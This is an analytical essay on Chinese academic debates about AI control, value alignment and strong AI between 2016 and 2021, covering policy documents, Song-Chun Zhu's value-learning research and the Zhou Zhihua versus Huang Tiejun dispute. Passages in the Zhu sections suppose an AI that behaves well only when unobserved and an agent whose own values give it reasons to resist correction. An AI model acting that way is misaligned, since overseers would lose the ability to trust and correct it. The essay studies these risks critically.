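# Chinese academic AI ethics from 2016 to 2021 and its ideas about control, values and long-term risk

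## The people, institutions and vocabulary of the debate

Between 2016 and 2021, Chinese scientists, philosophers and research institutes produced a loose collection of essays, lectures, statements of principle and technical papers on how people should live with increasingly capable machines. Much of it dealt with problems of the time, such as privacy and job losses. A smaller part addressed questions that Western researchers class as AI alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people want or value. These writers asked whether people could keep authority over a machine more capable than themselves and how such a machine could come to act on human values, and some doubted that anyone should build one.

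Few people outside China noticed the debate at the time. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) says that for most of the previous five years it was unclear whether Chinese scientists shared Western worries about extreme risks, and dates the first public concern to around 2020. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) starts slightly earlier, with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Both accounts come from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and focus mainly on influence on policy, which may be why they hardly mention the essays of 2017 and 2018.

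### AlphaGo and the Western books

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. More than 280 million people in China watched the livestreams, according to *CHINA.AI*, by the media anthropologist de Seta (2020). He quotes the investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China: "Overnight, China plunged into an artificial intelligence fever." A little over a year later AlphaGo beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. The authorities forbade Chinese websites to cover the match live, even in text, and de Seta thinks they were probably worried about national pride. Some viewers got around the ban by replaying the moves on their own boards.

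Some Chinese scientists had taken up the subject before AlphaGo drew attention to it. In 2015 Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, published an article on a "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, in the newsletter Logogram, Huang saw no fundamental barrier to such a machine and expected it partly because machines might improve themselves repeatedly. He thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. He was hopeful about the result but acknowledged that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen."

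Western books gave the debate some of its concepts. The most important for the later texts is *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, which CITIC Press published in Chinese in 2015. The terms "control problem" and "value loading" come from this book. It is harder to judge whether such books reached China's senior leaders. De Seta reports that observers spotted two books on AI, Pedro Domingos's *The Master Algorithm* and Brett King's *Augmented*, on the shelves behind Xi Jinping during his 2018 New Year address. The first is an introduction to machine learning and the second is about technology in daily life, so neither is chiefly about machines beyond human control.

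Legislators and officials also learned of Western worries indirectly, through lectures and reports that presented runaway machines and criminal uses of AI more or less together. In autumn 2018 the computer-vision researcher Tan Tieniu lectured to the standing committee of the national legislature. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, divided opinion into an "angel camp" and a "devil camp", which considers AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He then cited as evidence a report by Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and others on malicious use, which concerns harm that people do with AI. A think tank's white paper, published in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), traces public anxiety about AI from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

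### What the State Council asked for in 2017

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Most of the plan is about research, industry and national strength, but it also sets targets for ethics and law on the same timetable as the economic ones. The wording below follows the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a group that translates Chinese technology policy.

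| By | Size of the core AI industry | Ethics and law |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 150 billion yuan | first ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | over 400 billion yuan | first AI laws, ethical norms and policy systems; ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | over 1 trillion yuan | more comprehensive laws, norms and policy systems |

The State Council's detailed requests were mostly practical. It wanted research on civil and criminal liability, privacy and property, and a system for tracing responsibility when something went wrong. Driverless cars and service robots were to get safety rules first, because people were already using them. The council also called for two-tier supervision, with designers held accountable and applications monitored, and for penalties for the abuse of data.

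DigiChina's English translation of the State Council's (国务院) *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) obscures who one of the requested codes is for. The translation has "an ethical code of conduct and R&D design for AI products", but in the Chinese original the code is for the people who develop and design the products. On that reading, the code makes engineers responsible for behaving well and does not address what values a machine should hold. The same paragraph of the plan also calls for an "ethical and moral multi-level judgment structure", which could conceivably mean something inside a machine, but the State Council did not explain the phrase.

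The plan contains little about the distant future. The State Council told officials to focus on employment in the near term and on "social ethics" in the long term, without saying what that covered. It also named "robot alienation" as a problem for international study. The Chinese word for alienation, *yihua* (异化), suggests a thing turning strange or hostile to its makers. This is as close as the document gets to the fear of losing control, even though its research agenda includes mathematical models of general AI and hybrid systems whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level.

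The plan's main effect on scholars was probably to give them permission to write about AI ethics, since the cabinet had requested such work in July 2017. Xi repeated the request in October 2018 at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, where Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, gave the lecture. According to the official report, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), Xi called for more research on "legal, ethical, and social issues related to AI".

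### The institutions and their ties to the state

The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), China's main organisation for natural science research, runs its own institutes and answers directly to the State Council. Tan was its deputy secretary-general when he addressed the legislators. Yi Zeng, whose work recurs throughout the debate, is a professor at the CAS Institute of Automation and sits on the national committee for AI governance.

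The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) does the same job for philosophy, law and the social sciences, and also answers to the State Council. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang works there. CASS scholars also advise on policy. For example, a CASS research group on AI ethics review produced the unofficial draft of an AI law in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023).

The Chinese Academy of Engineering, a third body under the State Council, elects leading engineers as members, including Gao Wen, and advises the government on technology. The China Computer Federation is a professional society for people in computing. It has looser ties to the state, though it belongs to the China Association for Science and Technology, the official umbrella body for such societies.

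The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is the newest of the five. It opened on 14 November 2018 with Huang Tiejun as its first dean, and the science minister and the mayor of Beijing attended, according to Peking University's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy* (2018). Sources differ slightly on who founded it. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) credits the science ministry and the city government, which drew on a coalition of academic and business leaders, while the Beijing Municipal Government names its own science commission and Haidian District. MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025) reports that when the United States put BAAI on a trade blacklist in 2025, the academy protested that it was a private non-profit. BAAI had an obvious reason to stress its independence at that point, but its claim is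 compatible with the accounts of its founding, since public authorities launched an organisation that has non-profit status.

These ties affect how one should read the texts. Singer and colleagues describe academics as main channels for policy ideas in China, often as advisers to senior leaders, and note that university presidents are generally party officials. Sheehan thinks senior Chinese scientists often have more say in policy than their American peers. That influence requires some caution in public. Logogram argues that prominent scholars avoid contradicting the party's guidelines, and sometimes repeat a message on instruction, but can speak quite freely where the leadership has not yet settled its view. It had presumably not settled its view on superintelligence in 2018.

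### The core terms

Chinese writers of the period usually used the term "strong AI" (强人工智能, *qiang rengong zhineng*) for AI at or above the human level across all tasks. A program that learned Go, then medicine, then how to run a factory would qualify, but AlphaGo does not because it could play only Go. Some writers also required strong AI to be conscious. This causes much confusion, because one person may be denying that machines can have minds while another is predicting what machines will be able to do.

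Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system able to do the full range of human intellectual tasks. Tan explained AGI to the legislators in 2018 by contrasting it with specialised AI, which recognises faces or diagnoses skin cancer as well as a person but cannot work outside its field. He told them that general AI was "still in its starting phase". In practice, strong AI and AGI overlap heavily. A 2021 paper by Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and five colleagues uses strong AI in its Chinese title and AGI in its English one. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people in practically all intellectual abilities.

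A household robot can illustrate three more terms. Suppose its owner tells it to keep the study tidy, and it throws away a half-finished manuscript. That is a failure of alignment, because the robot followed the instruction literally without doing what the owner wanted. The control problem is how the owner could keep authority over the robot if it were much cleverer than the owner and could foresee every attempt to switch it off. Value loading is the attempt to give the robot the owner's values so that it acts on them. This is hard because nobody can write out in advance everything that matters in a study, let alone in a society. The present Chinese term for alignment, *jiazhi duiqi* (价值对齐), came into common use later, so a search for it will miss most of what Chinese authors wrote on the subject before 2021.

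"Controllable" (可控, *kekong*) can mean that people are able to control an AI system, which is the concern of the control problem. The ethical norms that the Ministry of Science and Technology (科学技术部) published in September 2021 reflect this sense, since they allow people to refuse an AI service and to break off an interaction or halt the system at any time. But when senior leaders spoke of controllable AI, Sheehan finds, the context pointed to national security and sovereign control over the technology. In this second sense, a chip that works as its users intend is still uncontrollable if a foreign government can stop China from buying it.

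The word *anquan* (安全) causes more trouble, because it covers both safety, which concerns accidental harm, and security, which concerns deliberate harm. The State Council used it in 2017 for food safety, cybersecurity and national security alike. Its best-known sentence on AI risk ends with this clause:

> 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控发展
> (*quebao rengong zhineng anquan, kekao, kekong fazhan*)

DigiChina translates the clause as "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". English readers will take "safe" to mean that the machines do not injure people. If the word were "secure", the clause would sound like a call for protection against spies and foreign suppliers, and DigiChina chose "secure" when Xi used nearly the same phrase in 2018. The surrounding paragraph does not show which meaning is intended, since it covers jobs and privacy as well as economic security and social stability.

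Translators have had to choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan* case by case. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), a government-backed white paper on AI standards has a section on "Safety, Ethics, and Privacy Issues". For another standards paper, CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper 2019 Edition* (2019), the translator judged "security" the better fit for most of the text. Sheehan writes "safety/security" when he cannot tell which is meant. The underlying ideas also differ to some extent, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. A Chinese document that calls for AI *anquan* is weak evidence of concern about alignment until one has read what risks it lists.

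### Eight cases, 2017 to 2021

Most of the people in this debate worked on the mainland. Some did not, and their work entered the same discussion all the same: Song-Chun Zhu, the author of the earliest case, was then a professor in Los Angeles. In order of date, with two that spread over several years, the cases are:

- 2017: Song-Chun Zhu proposes machines driven by values.
- 2018: Chinese scholars dispute whether anyone should build strong AI.
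- 2018: Zhao Tingyang publishes an essay on AI's near worries and distant dangers.
- From 2018: Yi Zeng's group at CAS develops the idea of harmonious AI.
- May 2019: BAAI, with universities and companies, issues the Beijing AI Principles.
- June 2019: the national AI governance committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会) releases eight principles, one of them on controllability, a notion to which the roboticist Chen Xiaoping gives a technical meaning with his closure criterion.
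- In the years to 2021: philosophers write Confucian accounts of moral machines, and some claim a distinctly Chinese outlook on AI.
- 2021: Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and their colleagues publish their paper on the risks of strong AI.

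## Song-Chun Zhu's 2017 proposal for machines driven by values

The earliest of the eight cases began in September 2017, when Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision researcher and professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), gave a two-and-a-half-hour lecture at the CAS Institute of Automation in Beijing. Tan Tieniu, who lectured to the national legislature a year later, was among those who had invited him. In November Zhu published the talk as an essay of about 40,000 characters, *浅谈人工智能:现状、任务、构架与统一* (roughly, "A brief discussion of AI: its present state, tasks, architecture and unification"). The essay was widely read in China.

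Zhu wrote partly to calm fears about AI. He complained that the media kept turning to a black-hole physicist, who had never worked on AI, for predictions of the end of humanity. He also retold a radio story in which two Facebook computers invent a language and a programmer saves mankind by unplugging them. In his view, people who did not understand AI had frightened themselves by passing such stories around. He was more concerned about how little the machines of 2017 could do. At a 2015 rescue contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, he was impressed by robots that drove cars and climbed stairs until he learned that students were controlling almost every movement.

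### The crow and the parrot

Zhu asked his readers to compare two birds of similar size. A parrot can repeat a sentence after hearing it a few times, but it does not connect the words with things or people. Zhu thought chatbots trained on data worked the same way.

His crow, which researchers filmed in Japan, cannot crack a nut by dropping it from the air, so it leaves the nut on a road for cars to crush. Eating in traffic is dangerous, so the crow watches a junction and works out how the lights, the crossing and the stopped cars are related. It then perches on a wire above a pedestrian crossing, drops the nut, and waits for the walk signal before going down to eat.

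The crow had not been trained with labelled examples, and a single mistake could have killed it. Zhu put its brain at less than 1% of the size of a human brain, running on 0.1 to 0.2 watts. He concluded that AI research should move from "big data, small tasks", such as recognising faces from millions of pictures, to "small data, big tasks". Language models trained on enormous amounts of text have since performed a wide range of tasks, so the parrot was a poor analogy for what AI can learn from data.

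Zhu's separate claim about values matters more for alignment. He thought intelligence required a physical world with causes and effects that an agent can learn. It also required a set of tasks and values that the agent has from the start, as evolution gave the crow its need for food and safety. Other tasks follow from these basic ones. He therefore thought a robot's builder should give it a body, some basic actions and a space of possible minds that includes value functions, and then leave it to find its own way of living.

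In Zhu's argument, "values" can mean either whatever drives the machine or the human preferences it has to learn. A cleaning robot, for example, might have a drive to keep its battery charged and also learn that its owner hates noise. Nearly all of Zhu's worked examples are about learned preferences, and he did not explain how these would override the drives if the two conflicted.

### Why games and ethics share a field

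Zhu divided AI into six fields: vision, language, cognition and reasoning, robotics, machine learning, and "games and ethics" (博弈与伦理). He grouped games with ethics partly for convenience and partly because he saw moral norms as temporary equilibria that people reach by competing and cooperating within physical limits. A new technology or policy can upset an equilibrium, and people then settle into another. As examples, he noted that American attitudes to abortion and homosexuality had changed since he arrived in the country, and that Chinese widows once could not remarry.

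Zhu argued that a fixed list of rules will not make a robot moral, because the rules differ between groups and go out of date. He offered an alternative at a DARPA meeting on whether robots might endanger people. He read the Chinese character for virtue, 德, as a picture of a crossroads, a heart and ten watching eyes. He said a robot that is unsure whether to do something should simulate how the people around it would react, and go ahead only if they would react well.

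Zhu's test has some appeal because it covers cases that no programmer foresaw, but it has two serious weaknesses. The first is that onlookers can approve of bad norms. Zhu recalled a rule in his home region that a woman must not let her shadow fall on an elder, and a robot following his test would have enforced it. The second is that a machine that can predict disapproval can also predict what people will fail to notice, so the test gives it no reason to behave well when nobody is looking, unless it considers how people would react if they knew everything.

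### Working out values from choices

A value function assigns a number to each situation, with higher numbers for situations the agent prefers. Zhu used Newton's term "fluents" for the quantities an action can change, such as the temperature of a kettle or a person's thirst. His value function, written U for utility, combines the reward from a state with the cost of reaching it. Each action changes some fluents and so raises or lowers U. Differentiating U shows which change would raise it fastest from any point.

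The method requires consistent preferences. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of numbers can represent those preferences. Zhu pictured consistent preferences as a landscape of value, with a crumpled shirt in the valley and a folded one at the summit. Each good fold is a step uphill, and a robot that has learned the landscape can fold a shirt it has never seen.

To learn human values, the robot has to run this backwards, from the steps people take to the shape of the hill. Western researchers call the general approach inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent watches 70 people enter a room with three chairs. It scores each chair from 0 to 5 for comfort and for nearness to the door, and assumes that

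value = w × comfort + (1 − w) × nearness.

The agent has to find w, the weight that people put on comfort.

| Chair | Comfort | Nearness | People who chose it | Value if w = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armchair | 5 | 1 | 40 | 3.7 |
| Office chair | 3 | 3 | 20 | 3.0 |
| Stool | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2.3 |

If people always take the best chair, one person taking the armchair shows only that w is above 0.5 for that person. To estimate w from the whole group, the agent has to allow for some randomness in people's choices. A common assumption is that the chance of choosing a chair is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. The armchair's value exceeds the office chair's by 4w − 2, so the armchair should be e^(4w − 2) times as popular. It was twice as popular, so 4w − 2 equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, and w is about 0.67. Comparing the office chair with the stool gives the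 same answer. The agent can now predict that people would choose a new chair scoring 4 on both counts more often than any of the other three.

The result depends on assumptions that no one can check from the choices alone. If people respond only half as strongly to differences in value as assumed, the same 70 choices imply a w of about 0.85. If the armchair also faces the window, an agent with no score for the view will attribute the view's appeal to comfort.

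Zhu's laboratory had already tried the idea with people sitting on real furniture. For *Inferring Forces and Learning Human Utilities From Videos* (2016), his doctoral student Yixin Zhu worked with Jiang and colleagues to record people sitting down, using depth cameras. They sorted the postures into 7 types and simulated the forces on 14 parts of the body. For each scene, their program generated more than 4,000 alternatives with bodies in random positions and orientations. It treated the observed person's choice as the best one and looked for weights that ranked it above as many alternatives as possible.

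When the program ranked poses by forces alone, the highest-ranked included lying on a desk and sitting upside down. Adding distances and directions, such as whether the sitter faced the monitor, eliminated these poses. Adding the effort of walking to the seat gave the most natural results. The program also found plausible seats in rooms outside its training data.

This evidence is modest, because doing better than randomly placed bodies is easy and only four people ranked the program's best poses as a check. In one scene, the program gave a chair without arms a lower score because the person it had observed had rested their arms while sitting. It could not distinguish a lasting preference from an accident.

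The group's main assumption, stated openly in *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020), an English account of its research programme, is that the people in a video choose nearly as well as they can and do not pretend. Zhu had likewise set deception aside in 2017. The assumption is reasonable for choices of chairs, since few people fake comfort and physics limits the possible explanations, but much less so for the values that people worry about in alignment. A smoker may wish to stop, and someone who buys the cheapest bread may simply be poor. To infer people's values from their choices, an observer seems to need to know a good deal already about their options, knowledge and self-control.

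### Beijing and the robot scouts

Zhu moved to Beijing in 2020. He is affiliated with Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which is separate from BAAI. His group published its most developed test of value learning, *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022), in *Science Robotics*. It replaced passive observation with a form of two-way communication between humans and robots, which removes some of the guesswork.

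The experiment was a computer game in which a human commander sends three robot scouts across a map of 20 by 20 squares, most of it hidden. The scouts have four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. The commander knows how much each goal matters, as percentages that add up to 100, while the scouts start by assuming 25% each. In each round, every scout proposes a move, and the commander accepts or rejects it.

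The scouts learn from these answers by making two assumptions about the commander. The first is that the commander is more likely to accept a proposal the more value it adds to the plan. This is the assumption about randomness from the chair example. At a standard setting, a proposal that adds one unit of value has about a 73% chance of acceptance. The second is that the commander is trying to teach them, and so will tend to pick whichever of the eight possible sets of answers would correct their estimate most. Fisac, Gates and colleagues had already modelled a human who teaches a robot this way in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017).

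Yuan and colleagues divided 135 players at random into three groups of 45, which differed only in how much the scouts explained. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

| What the scouts gave | Agreement between scouts' estimate and true weights | When players' reading of the scouts settled | Average playing time |
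|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | no improvement | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanation | 0.4 | 75% of the way through | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanation | 0.5 | halfway through | 32.3 minutes |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.5 means putting about three in four pairs of goals in the right order, compared with half by guessing. Explanations clearly helped, although the difference between 0.4 and 0.5 was not statistically significant. Full explanations mainly helped the players understand the scouts, and took about ten extra minutes.

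These numbers call for caution. The players were California undergraduates earning course credit, and the researchers dropped 13 people whose alignment scores were outliers, which is questionable in a study measuring alignment. They left the effect on the scouts' performance for later work. The researchers also supplied the percentages, so the scouts were inferring an assigned mission rather than anyone's own values.

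Players did not trust scouts that gave explanations any more than silent ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this may be because the scouts always reached their destination, so little was at stake. Bhat's later simulations, reported in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), fit that explanation, as shared values mattered for trust when the overall risk of a task was high.

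The scouts change their values to match the human commander's, while the commander only learns to understand the scouts and does not have to change values, so the word "bidirectional" in the title can mislead. The scouts also have no aims that could compete with the mission. The experiment therefore supports the part of Zhu's programme in which machines learn what people want, but it does not test whether machines should have values of their own. How continuing interaction changes both sides remains an open question, according to the review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025).

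In the Chinese press, Science and Technology Daily's *Fostering Robots' Value Alignment with Humans* (2022) credited a team led by a Peking University professor with giving machines a "heart". According to the research paper's disclosure statement, however, DARPA provided most of the money, and the research took place mainly at two Californian universities, with some of the analysis and writing done in Beijing.

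BIGAI has continued in the same direction. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) is about getting household robots to learn people's preferences and apply them to later chores, within what is physically possible. The robots use large language models, which come from the data-driven line of research that Zhu had compared to a parrot.

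### The (C, U, V) framework and a machine's own values

Zhu himself has kept to the stronger claim. The journalist Yuan Yuan (2025), in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, reports him as saying that general AI must find tasks for itself and make "autonomous value-driven" decisions. A year later he and five co-authors turned this into a mathematical framework. Di He, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework*, describe any agent by three components:

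- C is the cognitive architecture, which selects values and skills and turns them into plans.
- U is the set of "potential functions", meaning skills such as recognising objects or planning movements. In the 2017 essay the same letter had stood for utility.
- V is the set of value functions, from bodily needs to concern for a group.

For example, when an agent in a kitchen is hungry, C selects food from the values in V, then picks the skills in U that can find and cook it. C builds one graph of the kitchen as it is and another of the kitchen with a meal ready, and looks for a path between them.

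V grows with experience. It begins with the agent's own health, safety and comfort. Once these needs are sufficiently met, the agent starts to care about reputation and responsibility towards other individuals, and later about the good of society. Di He and colleagues ask when this growth ends, and call this the "stopping problem", after a problem Zhu raised in 2017. A monkey may stop learning because it cannot acquire a skill, such as flying, or because it sees nothing else worth wanting.

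The argument that such a machine would be safer is that a model like ChatGPT, though successful, learns from the writing of people with conflicting values and may reproduce the conflict. On this view, it would be better to define clear values in advance and let them guide the agent. The argument has some merit, because an agent that cares about the purpose of an instruction can fill the gaps in it. The robot that threw away the manuscript in the earlier example would have done better if it had cared about its owner's work.

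But defining an agent's values in advance does not guarantee where they will end up if V can acquire new dimensions and change its priorities. The proposal describes a simple case in which the value function stays fixed, ordinary reinforcement learning on a single task, but rejects it as too narrow to count as general intelligence. The kind of agent it calls for would be harder to direct in at least one respect, because an agent with its own reasons for acting could also have reasons to resist correction.

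Their mathematics does not settle the matter. They write the agent's development as

d(C, U, V)/dt = Evo(C, U, V, t),

where Evo stands for whatever rule drives the change, and then ask under what conditions the system stops moving. In the linear case it settles if every eigenvalue of the governing matrix is negative. A little algebra shows that it then settles at zero, with the parameters for skills and values all gone, so the example is best taken as an illustration of method. In another case the agent moves downhill on an "energy" function and may come to rest at a low point. Whether that point is good for people depends entirely on the energy function, which the authors leave open.

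Zhu has proposed an external check called the Tong Test, which draws on developmental tests for infants and grades an agent's values as well as its abilities. He presents it as a way to help with AI safety. The test could identify an agent whose values are already bad. It provides less assurance about an agent that passes and then keeps developing, and the framework gives people no specific way to correct V at that stage.

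## The 2018 dispute over whether strong AI should be built

Zhu assumed that researchers should try to build machines with general abilities. Two months after Zhu published his essay, Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, argued that they should not. Zhou's two-page article, "关于强人工智能" ("On strong AI"), came out in January 2018 in the *Communications of the CCF*, the magazine of the China Computer Federation. In February the magazine printed a two-page reply by Huang Tiejun, "也谈强人工智能" ("More on strong AI"). Huang thought people could not stop at weak AI, meaning systems that do particular jobs, and would be wrong to try.

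Both men were established figures in the field. Zhou's machine learning textbook had gone through more than 20 printings in about a year, and Huang would soon head BAAI.

### The singularity as junk science

The magazine had covered the subject before, in a different tone. Early in 2015, a translated American blog post spread on WeChat. It compared the birth of a superintelligence to an almighty god landing on earth, and asked whether the god would be kind. In *奇点理论* ("The singularity theory"), William Wang (2015), then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine's readers that they had no need at all to worry.

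Wang was criticizing Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who had predicted a "singularity" in 2045, when people would merge with machines and live for ever. Wang called this junk science because it had no mathematical statement, testable measure or repeatable experiment behind it. He searched the archive of an international AI association and found no papers by Kurzweil or about his theory. He also noted that Kurzweil sold expensive longevity pills. The machines of 2015 misheard children and people with strong accents, and programs could not reason or plan well.

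Wang had a fair case against Kurzweil's predicted date. But the absence of papers in an archive shows only that AI researchers were not studying the question, and the failures of speech recognition in 2015 are poor evidence about machines decades later. Zhou agreed with Wang that mainstream AI research was not pursuing strong AI, but unlike Wang, he took the danger seriously.

### Zhou's argument and its supporters

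Zhou was among those who required strong AI to be conscious and able to act on its own intentions. He made three claims about it:

1. Mainstream AI research has never aimed at strong AI, and progress in existing techniques will not produce it automatically.
2. Even researchers who wanted to build it would not know which way to go.
3. Even if strong AI is possible, researchers should not work on it. Anyone who seriously expects to succeed should leave it alone.

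Two months earlier he had told the *People's Daily* much the same thing about the field's aims. In that profile, which the university published in English as Nanjing University's *Artificial Intelligence*, he associated strong AI with science fiction films and said scientists mostly studied weak AI. He also recalled Japan's "fifth-generation" computing plan of the 1980s, which promised too much and was followed by disappointment and stagnation. He may have wanted to protect the field from another round of inflated hopes and from inflated fears.

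Zhou kept to this position at a forum recorded in Weijie Zhao's *Inspired, but not mimicking* (2022), where he said that computer scientists wanted "intelligent tools that obey and help humans". He saw no need for self-conscious organisms that might disobey people or even replace them on the planet. Tan Tieniu agreed, and called an agent with all of human intelligence "neither possible nor necessary". The psychologist Fu Xiaolan was less sure, since a robot meant to live among people as a counterpart might need self-consciousness.

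Others defended the claim that current methods do not come close to strong AI. Liu (2021), in *"Weak AI" is Likely to Never Become "Strong AI"*, treated weak and strong AI as separate research paradigms, even though weak AI had already surpassed people at image classification, Go and predicting protein structures. The distinction is sound if strong AI requires consciousness, but it is little help in judging how dangerous a "weak" system can become.

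### Huang's route through the brain

Huang answered that humanity could not remain satisfied with weak AI and that nobody could halt the evolution of intelligence. He also argued that science still had ultimate problems to solve, such as the mystery of consciousness. He thought strong AI could be built by imitating the brain in hardware.

Huang had set out the reasoning in a 2017 paper, *Imitating the Brain with Neurocomputer*. He thought engineers should build a machine that copies the brain's structure before trying to understand intelligence. Most researchers assume the opposite order, but Huang thought it was wrong because understanding the brain is among the hardest problems people face. Engineers would make electronic devices that behave like neurons and synapses, and connect them the way they are connected in a brain. Like neurons, the devices would communicate in brief pulses, or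 "spikes", whose timing carries information. Engineers would then give the machine senses and a body, train it, and let intelligence develop.

In *Brain-like Machine*, Huang, Yu and Liu (2019) reviewed the machines that such a programme would need and hoped that scientists would analyse the brain in enough detail within about 20 years. But at the 2022 forum, the neuroscientist Gu Yong said he did not think anyone would map the brain's connections within 50 or 100 years. He said a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, each with as many as 1,000 connections, which makes up to 86 trillion connections.

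Huang and Zhou both used aeroplanes to support their arguments. Huang cited the first aeroplane as an example of engineers succeeding by imitation before they had a full theory, while Zhou used it to show that people can achieve flight without copying a bird. So far, practical results have favoured Zhou. He said in 2022 that half a century of work on spiking had brought very limited success in algorithms. The systems that came closest to general ability were language models running on ordinary chips, and Huang's own academy became one of the first Chinese organisations to build them, with a model called Wudao. Huang still pursued brain-inspired AI, however, and co-wrote a review of the field, *Brain-inspired artificial intelligence research* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2024).

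Huang's claim that nobody can halt the process is also open to doubt. Unlike natural evolution, AI research depends on money, chips and skilled staff, all of which governments can restrict. He had better grounds for thinking that if one profession or country held back, others could continue. But this prediction about what people will do does not show that the result would be good.

### Whether "do not build it" is a safety policy

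Zhou's advice contains a principle of safety. It places a duty on the people able to build strong AI not to build it, and it does not depend on their finding a way to control it afterwards. But in 2018, if no one knew how to build strong AI, researchers could agree with all of Zhou's article and promise not to build it without changing their work.

The rule could change anyone's plans only if it included a test for when a project has come too close to strong AI. Consciousness is a poor test. He Sheng, a biophysicist at the 2022 forum, observed that science still lacks a good definition of it. A laboratory could build a system that outperformed people at planning, persuasion and programming, and still call it weak AI by arguing that it had no mind.

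The comparison with flight counts against Zhou here. In 2017 he said that aeroplanes fly higher and farther than birds, although they are less agile and cannot give birth to "little airplanes". By the same reasoning, a machine could outperform people at most tasks without being anything like a person inside. The limit on reproduction does not apply to programs, which anyone with enough computers can copy.

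Enforcement is a further difficulty. Wang Yanyu, a historian of science at CAS, warned in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI risk", 2020) that existing governance would struggle to contain the risks of strong AI, because ethical restraint loses its force, companies fail to regulate themselves, and innovators treat nothing as off limits. Zhou was relying on this kind of restraint. Such norms can hold for a long time, as the general refusal to clone human beings suggests, but no company stood to make large profits from human cloning.

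The 2018 article seems to me mainly a way of setting the question aside. Zhou's later remarks fit this reading. At the 2022 forum, he attributed public fear largely to a misunderstanding of what researchers were trying to do, and recommended better communication.

### What Huang's position requires

People who urge others to build strong AI, unlike those who only believe it will arrive, should offer either a plan for controlling it or a reason to think that things will go well without one.

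Huang had offered a reason in his 2015 article on the superbrain. According to Logogram, he hoped that such a machine would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity, and that people would escape their physical limits and merge into its "even more magnificent" evolution. If he was right, it would hardly matter whether people kept authority over the machine. But he gave little basis for expecting it to be generous. A copy of a human brain would at best have the capacities from which human character develops, and those capacities have produced cruel people as well as kind ones.

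Huang's method of copying the brain without first understanding it makes the problem harder. He Sheng told the forum that even a complete map of a zebrafish's brain, which is far simpler than a person's, would not reveal what the fish knows or remembers. Engineers who copied a human brain without understanding it could be just as ignorant of what it wanted. The main attraction of Huang's method is that it doesn't require this understanding, but for the same reason it needs a separate way to check or limit the machine.

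Huang did turn to the problem later, when he co-wrote the 2021 paper on the risks of strong AI. In 2023 he signed an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. He could support a short pause and still believe that nobody can halt the evolution of intelligence, but he had to assume that people can slow it down. By 2025 he preferred to speed up work on defences, saying that one should make stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp.

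The image suits attacks by criminals or hostile states, where the defender also has AI, but it is less convincing for a machine with its own aims, because the shield might have to be a machine of the same kind. Huang has called for as much investment in dealing with risks as in development, though he doubted this was realistic. His own academy, BAAI, does not seem to have met that standard, because Logogram finds that it has not been a major producer of safety research. Since 2015 he has forecast AGI for about 2045, which is also Kurzweil's year for the singularity.

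### Zhang Bo and the loss of control

Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, offered a third view in 2018. He had helped set up Tsinghua University's AI group in 1978, and he headed the task force behind the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Recommendations for the Development of the AI Industry in China* (2019). In "走向真正的人工智能" ("Towards real AI") he argued that existing AI's basic methods were flawed, that researchers had to move towards machines that understand, and that true AI was still very far off.

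Zhang's view sounds close to Zhou's, but he drew a different lesson from the flaws. He described the first generation of AI as rigid, rule-based expert systems. The second learns from data and is hard to explain, easy to break and hard to control. He thought a third generation should combine knowledge with data to fix these problems. Zhang therefore saw control as a problem even for weak AI. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only once the robots approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary."

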